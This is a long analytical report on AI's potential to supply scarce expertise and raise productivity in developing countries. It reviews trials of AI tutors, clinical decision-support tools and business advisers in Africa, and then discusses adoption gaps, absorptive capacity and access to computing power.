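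Newcomers have an additional problem, because a country without a reputation would normally start with simple calls and data entry. That makes Kenya's goal of a million outsourcing jobs in five years look ambitious. The Philippines, with fluent English and an established industry, added about 740,000 in the nine years to 2025, and for most of that time it had no competition from generative AI.

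## Cheap expertise: what trials of AI in poorer countries found

Kenya's call-centre workers compete with the same language models that clinics in Nairobi now use to check diagnoses. The argument that AI can supply scarce expertise is about uses like the clinics'. The shortage of skills is easy to show, and trials suggest that AI can make up for part of it. But two of the better trials found that AI helped people who were already doing well more than those who were struggling.

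### How scarce the experts are

| Expert | Where they are scarce | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 0.3 per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa | 3.9 per 1,000 in the OECD |
| Radiologists | 1 per million people in low-income countries, 14 in lower-middle-income countries | 104 per million in high-income countries |
| Farm advisers | 1 per 5,000 farmers in India | 1 per 400 to 1,100 under India's own guidelines |

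The figures for doctors come from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from the *World Development Report 2026*. Good teaching is scarce too. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that fewer than 15 per cent of students in Africa reach minimum proficiency in maths by the end of middle school.

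A shortage of experts matters only if experts make a difference, and in Nigerian clinics they do. A large randomised trial by Okeke (2023) found that sending one additional doctor to a public clinic improved both the care and the patients' health, according to Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

The value of advice depends on how much it improves people's decisions. Suppose a program picks the right treatment for 80 per cent of patients. A doctor who is right 85 per cent of the time has nothing to gain from it, but a health worker who is right 50 per cent of the time could gain 30 percentage points. The same program should therefore help most where there are the fewest experts. This assumes that the health worker gives the program the right information and acts on its answer, but in several trials people did not reliably do either.

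### Tutors

Rori is a maths tutor that pupils use over WhatsApp. It sets short exercises and gives a hint, then a worked solution, when a pupil gets stuck. Henkel and colleagues randomly assigned 11 schools in Ghana, five to use Rori and six to carry on as before. Pupils with Rori used it for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Between February and August 2023, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 in the other schools. Henkel and colleagues suggest the difference might amount to a year of schooling or more, at a cost of about $5 a pupil.

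The true effect of the software is probably smaller. Pupils with Rori also got an extra hour of maths a week, which may explain some of the gain. The analysis treats 477 pupils as independent, although only 11 schools were randomly assigned, so a few unusually good schools could account for some of the difference. 30 per cent of the pupils with Rori missed the final test, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If the absentees were those who had learned least, the measured gain is too large.

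In mid-2024, the World Bank ran a trial of a general-purpose chatbot in Benin City, Nigeria, with about 800 pupils from nine public secondary schools (Vota, 2025). Pupils who won places attended twelve 90-minute English classes after school, in which a teacher led them through exercises with Microsoft Copilot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that after six weeks they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils without the classes. The gain on the schools' own third-term exams was 0.21 standard deviations.

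A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* converts a gain of 0.31 standard deviations into "1.5–2 years of typical schooling". The conversion gives such a large figure for 18 hours of classes because pupils in low- and middle-income countries learn little in a normal year. A full standard deviation there corresponds to at least 4.7 years of school, so a normal year adds only about 0.2. Here too, the comparison group had no additional lessons, and only pupils who had said they were interested could take part.

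The best test of the software itself comes from Sierra Leone, because AI replaced ordinary lessons there instead of adding to them. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes, chosen at random, were to spend two of their four weekly maths periods working in pairs with Google's Gemini model. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.

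| Trial | Subject | What the comparison group did | Gain in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghana | Maths | Study hall without Rori | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | English | No after-school class | 0.31 |
| Sierra Leone | Maths | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 |

Google has an interest in the Sierra Leone result, but it registered its analysis in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. Only 1,423 pupils sat both tests, though according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists log their trials, dropping out was not linked to being in a Gemini class. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, so some of the gain may have come from excitement about the devices.

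Stronger pupils gained more. Google and Fab AI estimate that a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who began the same distance below it gained only 0.06. They suspect that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the second group back. Unlike a human tutor, who can notice that a child is lost, a chatbot depends on the child to type a question.

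Other studies have found smaller effects. The *World Development Report 2026* averages 17 estimates from six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, and finds a gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions, which is still roughly half a year of school. In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot interface did worse than their classmates once they lost access to it, probably because they had let it solve the problems for them. A version with safeguards against this largely avoided the harm.

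AI can also help students through their teachers. In a field experiment in Brazil, software graded and commented on essays, which left teachers more time to discuss structure and argument with their students. The students did better on a college entrance exam.

### Second opinions in clinics

In Kenya, many patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a doctor. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads the officer's notes during a visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped catch a baby's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

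In the first large study, which covered 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI, which supplied the model and took part in the research. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But reviewers identified errors by reading visit records, so the study could not show whether patients got better.

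Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial that followed the patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 people, with AI Consult switched on for about half the officers. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. But the two groups attended different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

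A benefit of that size would be cheap. The model cost 4 cents a patient, so avoiding five failures per 1,000 patients would cost $8 per failure, excluding the cost of building the tool and running the record system. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays. A heart defect that an officer misses may not cause trouble within 14 days, so the trial could have failed to count some of the tool's most valuable catches.

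Clinicians often ignored good advice or followed only part of it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in another 57 per cent. Penda's clinics are also private, urban and already well supervised, so they have less room to improve than a rural public clinic.

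Abaluck and colleagues tested a similar tool with less qualified staff, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans, usually without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the tool and changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients, but the doctors saw little or no improvement in the revised plans.

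The study also checked the plans against laboratory tests. The model's advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The revised plans did not detect significantly more illness. Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models learn mostly from the records and habits of rich countries' health systems, so they may misjudge which diseases are likely elsewhere. That might explain the needless tests, but not why the model's advice on malaria tests was right.

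The tool in Kano had two problems that better medical knowledge alone would not solve. It relied on the health worker's notes, so it could not take account of symptoms the worker had missed. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the doctor's account of the symptoms instead, its advice improved, but not enough to close much of the gap between health workers and doctors. The health workers also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad. They adopted about a third of the tool's suggestions, and did hardly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

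The Kano study casts doubt on Penda's earlier error counts. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the plans written with AI, but doctors who had met the patients did not. AI makes notes more complete and better organised, which impresses readers even if the patient's care is no better.

Few studies go further than this. A search in March 2026, described in the *World Development Report 2026*, found 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions. Only 17 (0.2 per cent) tested a tool for front-line staff with real patients in a poorer country or a similar setting and measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. The World Bank concludes that language models in front-line health care are not yet a priority for governments. That is a fair reading of the results so far, but both trials used models from early or mid-2025, and today's are much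 more capable. Newer models may give better advice, though they will still depend on what the health worker notices.

### Advice for small businesses

A trial in Kenya comes close to testing Ravi Venkatesan's suggestion that a vegetable seller could double her earnings with AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024 draft) studied 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything over WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. The adviser cost a few dollars per person, while most training courses cost hundreds.

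On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit over the next two months. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done about 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain.

The researchers' first explanation was that struggling owners asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops that explanation. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The adviser offered three to five suggestions at a time. An owner with good judgement could pick the one that suited the business, while another might spend scarce cash on the wrong one.

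In the Philippine call centres, by contrast, the least experienced workers gained the most, perhaps because they could send the AI's suggested replies almost unchanged. Shopkeepers make more decisions that the AI can neither observe nor carry out.

The business owners in the Kenyan trial were not typical of small traders in poor countries. Otis and colleagues recruited them through Facebook advertisements, and the median owner was 26 and had a college degree. Traders with less schooling might find it even harder to pick out the useful advice.

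### Reading scans and forecasting rain

Using a predictive system takes less skill than using a chatbot. An X-ray contains the evidence of disease, so the result doesn't depend on how well a nurse describes the patient. The system also gives a simpler answer, such as "refer this person for a tuberculosis test".

The results are correspondingly better. The *World Development Report 2026* cites a trial in Bangladesh in which AI screening for diabetic eye disease let clinics see 39.5 per cent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate result from AI were 30 per cent more likely to follow up a referral than those who had to wait for a person to read the image, so speed alone was useful, whether or not the AI was more accurate.

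Whether such tools are worth the money depends on what they replace. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. In Nigeria, health camps added portable X-ray machines and the same kind of software to a symptom check. They found only eight more cases, and the machines and licences raised the cost considerably.

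Predictive AI also fails when the data contain little information about the question. In Bangladesh, researchers tried to find the poorest households from mobile phone records, so that the government could send them cash. The model found 32 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent for a conventional survey of possessions and 21 per cent for choosing households at random.

Farmers can gain a lot from a good forecast, because they have to decide what to plant, and how much to spend on seed and fertiliser, before they know when the rains will come. Burlig and colleagues (2025) gave farmers in Telangana, in southern India, a forecast of the monsoon. According to the *World Development Report 2026*, the benefits were more than half as large as those of big irrigation schemes, which cost far more to build. The study measures the value of a forecast, whatever method produced it. AI can make forecasts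 without a supercomputer, so weather services in poor countries can afford to produce their own.

The evidence for AI farm advisers is weaker. Users of one chatbot in seven African countries had harvests 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it, but farmers who sign up for a new service are often already more capable or better off. A randomised evaluation of a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha found bigger harvests and fewer severe losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. That service started in 2018 and added AI later, so its success is mainly evidence that cheap advice works.

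Phone advice is already very cheap. The Odisha service costs about 15 cents a farmer each year, compared with $30 to $35 for in-person advice. The World Bank expects generative AI to reduce costs further, but its figure is "less than $1" per conversation. At 50 cents, one conversation would cost as much as three years of the Odisha service. To justify the extra cost, a chatbot would have to answer questions that a standard message cannot, such as what is wrong with a particular leaf. Its mistakes also do more damage than a tutor's, since the wrong dose of pesticide can ruin a crop.

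### A century's work in a decade

The World Bank's claim that AI could do a century's work in a decade makes most sense as a claim about how quickly services could reach people, not as a forecast about income. The services Indermit Gill lists in the Bank's announcement are medical care, education, courts and farm advice.

Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, while a common minimum standard is 100. If the number per million grew by 5 per cent a year, they would need 94 years to reach that standard. A health ministry could put AI software on its existing X-ray machines within ten years, but the software would do only part of a radiologist's job, and many clinics have no X-ray machine. Schools have similar gaps. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet.

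Fitting a century of income growth into a decade would be extraordinary. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for a century becomes about seven times as rich. To do that in a decade, it would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year. Nothing in the trials points to growth on that scale.

The World Bank says that AI could significantly improve growth in developing countries before 2030, but its figures give little reason to expect them to gain more than rich countries. It estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 per cent in high-income ones. AI would therefore help poorer countries catch up only if it made a bigger difference to each affected job there. The argument about scarce experts implies that it would, but the Kenyan and Nigerian trials have not yet shown this.

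### From a test score to a wage

None of the African tutoring trials followed pupils into work, so any estimate of the effect on income needs assumptions. Imagine a country that gives every 13-year-old a tutor like the one in Sierra Leone, starting this year. Suppose that:

- the gain is permanent and equals 1.2 years of additional learning, the lower end of Google and Fab AI's range
- each year of learning raises adult earnings by 8 per cent
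- everyone works from 18 to 60, with equal numbers at each age.

Each pupil then earns about 10 per cent more as an adult. The first group starts work after five years, and another joins the workforce each year after that.

| Years from now | Share of workers who had the tutor | Rise in average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 36% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 60% | 6% |
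| 47 | 100% | 10% |

If output rose in line with earnings, a 10 per cent rise spread over 47 years would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. A country with output of $2,000 a head would end up with $2,200. A frontier economy with $60,000 a head would then be 27 times as rich instead of 30, provided its own pupils gained nothing from AI. With the World Bank's average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, earnings would rise by only about 4.5 per cent.

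Many poor countries have young populations, so they would see the gains somewhat sooner. But employers may pay for a certificate as well as for knowledge, and an AI tutor provides only the knowledge. Better-educated school-leavers also need jobs that use their skills, and AI is slowing graduate hiring in some of the service industries that might have employed them.

The result would be far larger if gains built up year after year. Six years of tutoring, each adding 1.2 years of learning, would raise earnings by about 74 per cent and reduce the ratio from 30 to 17. But the longest of the three African trials lasted about seven months, and some of the early enthusiasm may wear off. The trials have not measured whether a second and third year of AI tutoring add as much as the first, and this is the most important gap in their evidence.

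Better health care would probably also raise income slowly, and much of its value does not show up in income per person. When a clinic saves a child's life by catching a heart defect, the country's income is divided among one more person.

Advice to people who are already working raises output sooner. Suppose farming makes up a quarter of a country's output, and a phone service raises harvests by 5 per cent for half the country's farmers. National output would then rise by about 0.6 per cent within a season or two. After that, the advice only keeps harvests at the new level, so growth returns to its old rate unless the advice keeps improving or reaches more farmers.

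## From having AI to producing more with it

A farm advice service raises harvests only if farmers use it and then change what they do in the field. The expertise argument therefore holds only if poor countries have access to AI, which depends on chips, electricity and prices, and if their firms and public services use it to produce more.

Four measures are easy to confuse here. Take a bookkeeper at a small company in Nairobi:

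- The job has high exposure if AI could do or assist much of the work.
- Adoption begins when the bookkeeper uses AI at all, perhaps to polish an email once a week.
- Use is intensive if the company has reorganised its invoicing so that AI handles every bill.
- Productivity rises if the company then serves more customers with the same staff.

Each of these can be high while the next is low.

### Which jobs AI could change

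The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this year's *World Development Report*, sorts exposed jobs into those that AI would probably automate and those that it would probably make more productive:

| Share of jobs | Developing economies | High-income economies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Developing economies have far fewer jobs that AI might replace and nearly as many that it might improve.

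In the foreword, Indermit Gill writes that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure fits the table, but the second is more than twice the table's share for rich countries. Gill may have counted both kinds of exposed job for rich countries, since 14.2 and 18.7 add up to 32.9. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) gives a similar total, 30 to 32 per cent, from a background study for the report. Gill may instead have used a looser definition. The table includes roughly the most exposed quarter of occupations, while some researchers count the top half and get much higher shares. Either way, 14.2 per cent is the better figure to compare with 4.5.

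Estimates of this kind start with tasks. Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, had 1,640 workers judge how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on them then scored nearly 30,000 tasks. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined the resulting scores for each occupation with employment figures from 141 countries:

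*national exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of workers × exposure score)*

If a fifth of a country's workers are clerks with a score of 0.6 and the rest are farmers with a score of 0.1, the country's average score is 0.2. Actual country scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The share of people in white-collar jobs accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores between countries. Office and knowledge work provides 61 per cent of jobs in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique.

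The tasks come from Polish job descriptions, which is a weakness because, according to Dawn, people in poorer countries do less analytical work and use computers less than people with the same job title in richer ones. The study behind the World Bank's shares tries to adjust for this difference, but Murugan and colleagues do not, so they probably overstate exposure in poor countries.

Murugan and colleagues account for remittances, which other estimates miss. Remittances from Russia are equivalent to 37 per cent of Tajikistan's GDP, so the country could lose income if AI replaced Tajik workers there, even if it changed little in Tajikistan. They find that including remittances raises Tajikistan's exposure from below average to above average. This assumes that migrants' jobs are as exposed as those of other workers in Russia, which is doubtful for manual jobs such as bricklaying.

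### Trying AI and relying on it

Use varies between countries much more than exposure does. The World Bank reports that in April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although exposure was only 3 times as high.

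These figures come from web traffic, which counts a person with several devices more than once and so probably inflates use in rich countries. But they leave out people who are offline. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries have internet access, so fewer than 2 in 1,000 people there were using ChatGPT.

Data from AI companies for early 2026 show a similar pattern. Murugan and colleagues compared their exposure scores with Anthropic's data on use of its Claude chatbot during one week in February, and with Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the first quarter. Countries with an exposure score 0.10 higher tend to have 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person, and the share of people using any generative AI tends to be 19 percentage points higher. On that trend, Luxembourg, which has 2.6 times Burundi's exposure, would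 use Claude roughly 300 times as much per person. More exposed countries also tend to be richer, so exposure alone can't explain a difference of that size.

AI has reached poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did. These countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich countries began using it, electricity after about 40 years, and computers and the internet after about 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. But the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose work the World Bank cites, found that even as new technologies arrived sooner, the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them widened with each wave.

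Firms show the same difference between trying AI and relying on it. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and compared them with firms in the United States:

| Firm size | Chatbots, six countries | Chatbots, US | Agents or automated workflows, six countries | Agents or automated workflows, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
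| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |
| All firms with 5 or more workers | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

As the foreword says, small firms in the six countries are not far behind American ones in using chatbots. But larger American firms are three times as likely as larger firms in the six countries to use agents or automated workflows. The World Bank also scored firms on how sophisticated their use of AI was, with the average large American firm set at 100. Larger firms in the six countries averaged about 48 points lower. In India, the largest of the six, 23 per cent of formal firms use some form of AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

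The survey does not cover most workers in poor countries. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Many of these businesses are unregistered or have fewer than five workers, so the true gap in use is probably wider than the one in the table.

A mobile signal alone doesn't get people online, either. Of the about 3.4 billion people worldwide without mobile internet access, 3.1 billion live within reach of a signal but stay offline for other reasons, including cost.

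People may make fuller use of AI with practice. Ask Viamo Anything is an AI service that people can call from a basic phone to ask questions aloud. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, new callers typically had one exchange, on one or two topics. After five to ten calls, they had about five exchanges on three to five topics. Part of this increase may come from less satisfied callers dropping out.

Low adoption is sometimes sensible. A shop with low-paid cashiers has little reason to buy an AI checkout, just as a Bangladeshi garment factory has little reason to buy sewing robots.

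### Why output lags behind use

Faster work on one task doesn't make a whole firm more productive by the same amount. In one randomised trial, AI cut the time that office workers spent on email by 12 per cent. If email takes up a fifth of a 40-hour week, that frees about an hour a week. The firm gains only if workers use that hour for something worthwhile.

In another trial, programmers using AI finished a coding task in 56 per cent less time. Yet the World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European firms which found that AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Most of those years came before today's AI agents, so the effect may be larger now. But even a capable agent helps little if a manager still takes a week to approve its work.

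Earlier technologies also took time to raise productivity. Factories had to redesign their layouts before they gained much from electricity, and businesses spent years changing their procedures before computers made them more productive. Such changes depend on good management, and the World Bank's survey suggests that good management matters for AI too. In the six developing countries, firms with better-than-average management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. The gap may partly reflect other strengths of well-run firms, such as more money to spend.

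Public services face similar problems. Google tested software that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs taken by nurses. The software rejected more than 20 per cent of the photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours in one day. AI screening for the same disease later worked well in Bangladesh, so clinics can overcome these obstacles, but they have to overcome all of them before they can treat more people.

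Governments may also struggle to learn from their mistakes. More than half of the agencies the World Bank surveyed had no system for evaluating how well AI performs. Without one, a ministry may keep paying for a tool that doesn't work and fail to expand one that does.

### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the ability of a country's firms and institutions to turn available technology into higher productivity. It depends on schooling, management, finance and public administration. In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps argued that educated people help an economy adopt technology invented elsewhere, as well as being more productive in their existing jobs. Equipment alone often achieves little. For example, some of the first tractors in sub-Saharan Africa stood idle because credit, fuel or repair shops were scarce.

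Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, asked how hard it has been for countries to acquire this ability. They measured each country's capital, human capital and productivity relative to the United States from 1960 to 2015. Their measure of human capital is based on schooling. By productivity they mean total factor productivity, which is output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. For each measure, they divided countries into four equal groups in 1975, kept the boundaries fixed, and recorded which group each country was in five years later. This gave them 1,097 five-year transitions:

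| Measure | Chance of leaving the lowest group within five years | Mean time to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 31.0% | 16.1 years |
| Human capital | 15.9% | 31.5 years |
| Productivity | 11.4% | 44.0 years |

The waiting times follow directly from the chances:

*mean time to leave = 5 years ÷ chance of leaving in each five-year period*

If one country in ten leaves in each five-year period, the average wait is ten periods, or 50 years. For productivity, 11.4% leave in each period, so the average wait is about 44 years.

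Countries therefore found it easier to acquire machines and schooling than to become good at using them. Those that left the lowest productivity group often returned. Over five years, 18.5 per cent of countries in the second-lowest group fell back into the lowest, slightly more than the share that moved up.

Imam and Temple then split the observations at the median level of human capital. Countries below the median took an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above it. This means that countries with less human capital had about a 6 per cent chance of leaving per period, compared with 18 per cent for the others. At those rates, 72 per cent of the countries with less human capital would not yet have left after 25 years, compared with 37 per cent of those with more.

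Imam and Temple do not claim that schooling caused this difference. Countries with more human capital tend to have better management, infrastructure and institutions, any of which could be responsible. They also tend to be richer and to start closer to the boundary of the lowest group. Once Imam and Temple control for income and exact starting productivity, human capital no longer predicts which countries leave that group.

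Human capital still predicts how fast productivity grows. If two countries have the same income, capital and starting productivity, but human capital in one is higher by a tenth of the American level, that country's productivity grows about 2 per cent more over five years. This is better evidence for absorptive capacity than the gap between 79 and 28 years, though it is still a correlation.

The waiting times are also rough estimates. The average time to leave the lowest group falls from 44 years to 8 if the group is defined as countries below 20 per cent of American productivity, instead of below 65 per cent as in the main results. Imam and Temple also report that using ten-year periods cuts the average to 30 years, but this looks like a mistake, because the other results in the same comparison imply a wait of between 42 and 65 years. Counting each ten-year period as five years would produce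 the 30-year figure.

The spread of computers and the internet does not seem to have made it easier to leave the lowest group. The probability of leaving in each five-year period was 13.0 per cent before 1995 and 8.9 per cent afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, poorer countries were starting to catch up in the later period, but the fastest growth was in the middle of the income range. Better technology can therefore help many countries catch up without doing much for the least productive.

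Imam and Temple conclude that AI will help developing countries catch up only if it makes it easier to learn about new methods, adapt them to local conditions and check that they work. If it mainly makes skilled people more productive, countries that already have many skilled people will gain most. In one of their scenarios, AI improves every country's chance of moving up, and the average time to leave the lowest productivity group falls from 44 years to 29. In another, the benefits go mainly to countries with more human capital, and the average time rises to 59 years. Both scenarios rest on assumed effects of AI, since the data end in 2015.

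### When a cheap tool is enough

Some technologies need very little absorptive capacity. Mobile phones spread quickly among fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, because they solved a specific problem. With a phone, a crew could compare prices at several markets before deciding where to land its catch. Imam and Temple take the example from a 2007 study by the economist Robert Jensen.

Suppose a crew has caught 200 kilos of sardines. The nearest market pays 4 rupees a kilo because other boats have already landed there, while another market along the coast pays 7. A phone call to check prices is worth 600 rupees, less the extra fuel. The crew already has a boat, a catch and buyers, so it needs only price information to benefit, not a new business plan or a trained manager.

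Some uses of AI rely on services that already exist. Kenya's judiciary uses it to assign more than 10,000 court cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, which has helped to reduce a large backlog, according to the World Bank. The courts already had the mediators but needed a quicker way to match them to cases. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often, though seeking care could help only where there was a clinic to go to.

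A phone app called Nuru identifies crop diseases without an internet connection, and it has outperformed farm advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves. But a farmer may still be unable to afford the treatment, in which case a better diagnosis won't save the crop.

The gain from a tool like mobile phones in Kerala is also limited. Once every crew sells at the best available price, further growth has to come from other improvements, such as better boats or cold storage. To keep catching up, a country has to solve one such problem after another, which again requires absorptive capacity.

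AI might supply some of that capacity itself, for example by giving small firms the management advice they lack. But in the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, owners whose businesses were already struggling did worse with it.

Training may help firms use AI better. In Czechia, a programme that showed firms a range of AI tools and let them learn from one another raised adoption by 26 per cent. In another study, start-ups in middle- and high-income countries heard how other firms had used AI successfully. Their adoption rose by 44 per cent and their revenue almost doubled. But Czechia is a high-income country, and the start-ups had already joined a programme for promising young companies, so a market trader might gain much less.

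More capable AI could reduce the need for training. An agent that keeps a shop's accounts requires less judgement from the owner than a chatbot that offers several suggestions to choose from. The owner would still have to give the agent accurate records and notice errors in the accounts.

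## Access to computing power, chips and models

A shopkeeper in Accra can hand her accounts to an AI agent only if the agent runs on a computer that she can reach. Most such computers are in rich countries or China. Commentators call this the "compute gap", where compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. The phrase covers four needs with very different costs:

| Need | What it takes | Example of the cost |
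| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a frontier model | A huge cluster of advanced chips | More than $7 billion in hardware for the most expensive cluster in June 2025 |
| Adapt an existing model | An open-weight model, and a few dozen chips for days or weeks | About $65,000 for 64 chips over two weeks, if each rents for $3 an hour |
| Run a model locally | An open-weight model and a good computer | One graphics card for a small model, many for a large one |
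| Rent a model over the internet | A phone or computer, and a connection | 4 cents a patient at Penda's clinics in Kenya |

Frontier models are the most advanced of their time. An open-weight model has publicly available parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it.

A country can achieve catch-up growth without training frontier models. South Korea grew with imported machinery, and the expertise argument is about clinics, schools and firms that use AI. Most of them only need to rent access to a model. Some also need to adapt a model that lacks enough information about a local language or local diseases, and a clinic with an unreliable internet connection may need to run a model on its own computers.

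Training large AI models is too expensive for almost every developing economy except China. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The World Bank projects that five American technology companies will spend about $775 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than the GDP of Argentina.

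### Where the data centres are

In the best-known census, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at the University of Oxford looked at where nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe rent out AI chips. They found 132 clusters of data centres with such chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26 of the clusters, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

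The Oxford researchers call 24 of the 33 countries the "Compute North" because their chips were good enough to train models. The other nine, the "Compute South", had chips good enough only to run models. Everywhere else is a "Compute Desert", a term *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses for places with no meaningful AI computing capacity. But the census dates from 2025 and leaves out smaller local companies, so a country in the "desert" may still have some AI chips.

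Data-centre capacity is just as unevenly distributed. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* covers co-location centres, which rent space to many customers. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 per cent of this capacity and 17 per cent of the world's people. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had 18 per cent of the capacity, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. The figures exclude the giant centres that technology companies build for themselves, so AI chips are probably even more concentrated.

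Newer counts of data centres can mislead, because a small server hall and a giant AI cluster each count as one. *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) reports 348 in India and 269 in Japan. Capacity differs widely even among big AI centres. Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

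Investment in computing power is spreading to developing economies. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists billion-dollar data centre investments in Kenya and Malaysia, a $15 billion commitment by Google in India and a project in Armenia with 50,000 AI chips.

The location of the chips hardly matters to people who rent AI. A message takes a fraction of a second to travel from Nairobi to a data centre in Europe and back, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer.

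### What it costs to rent a model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

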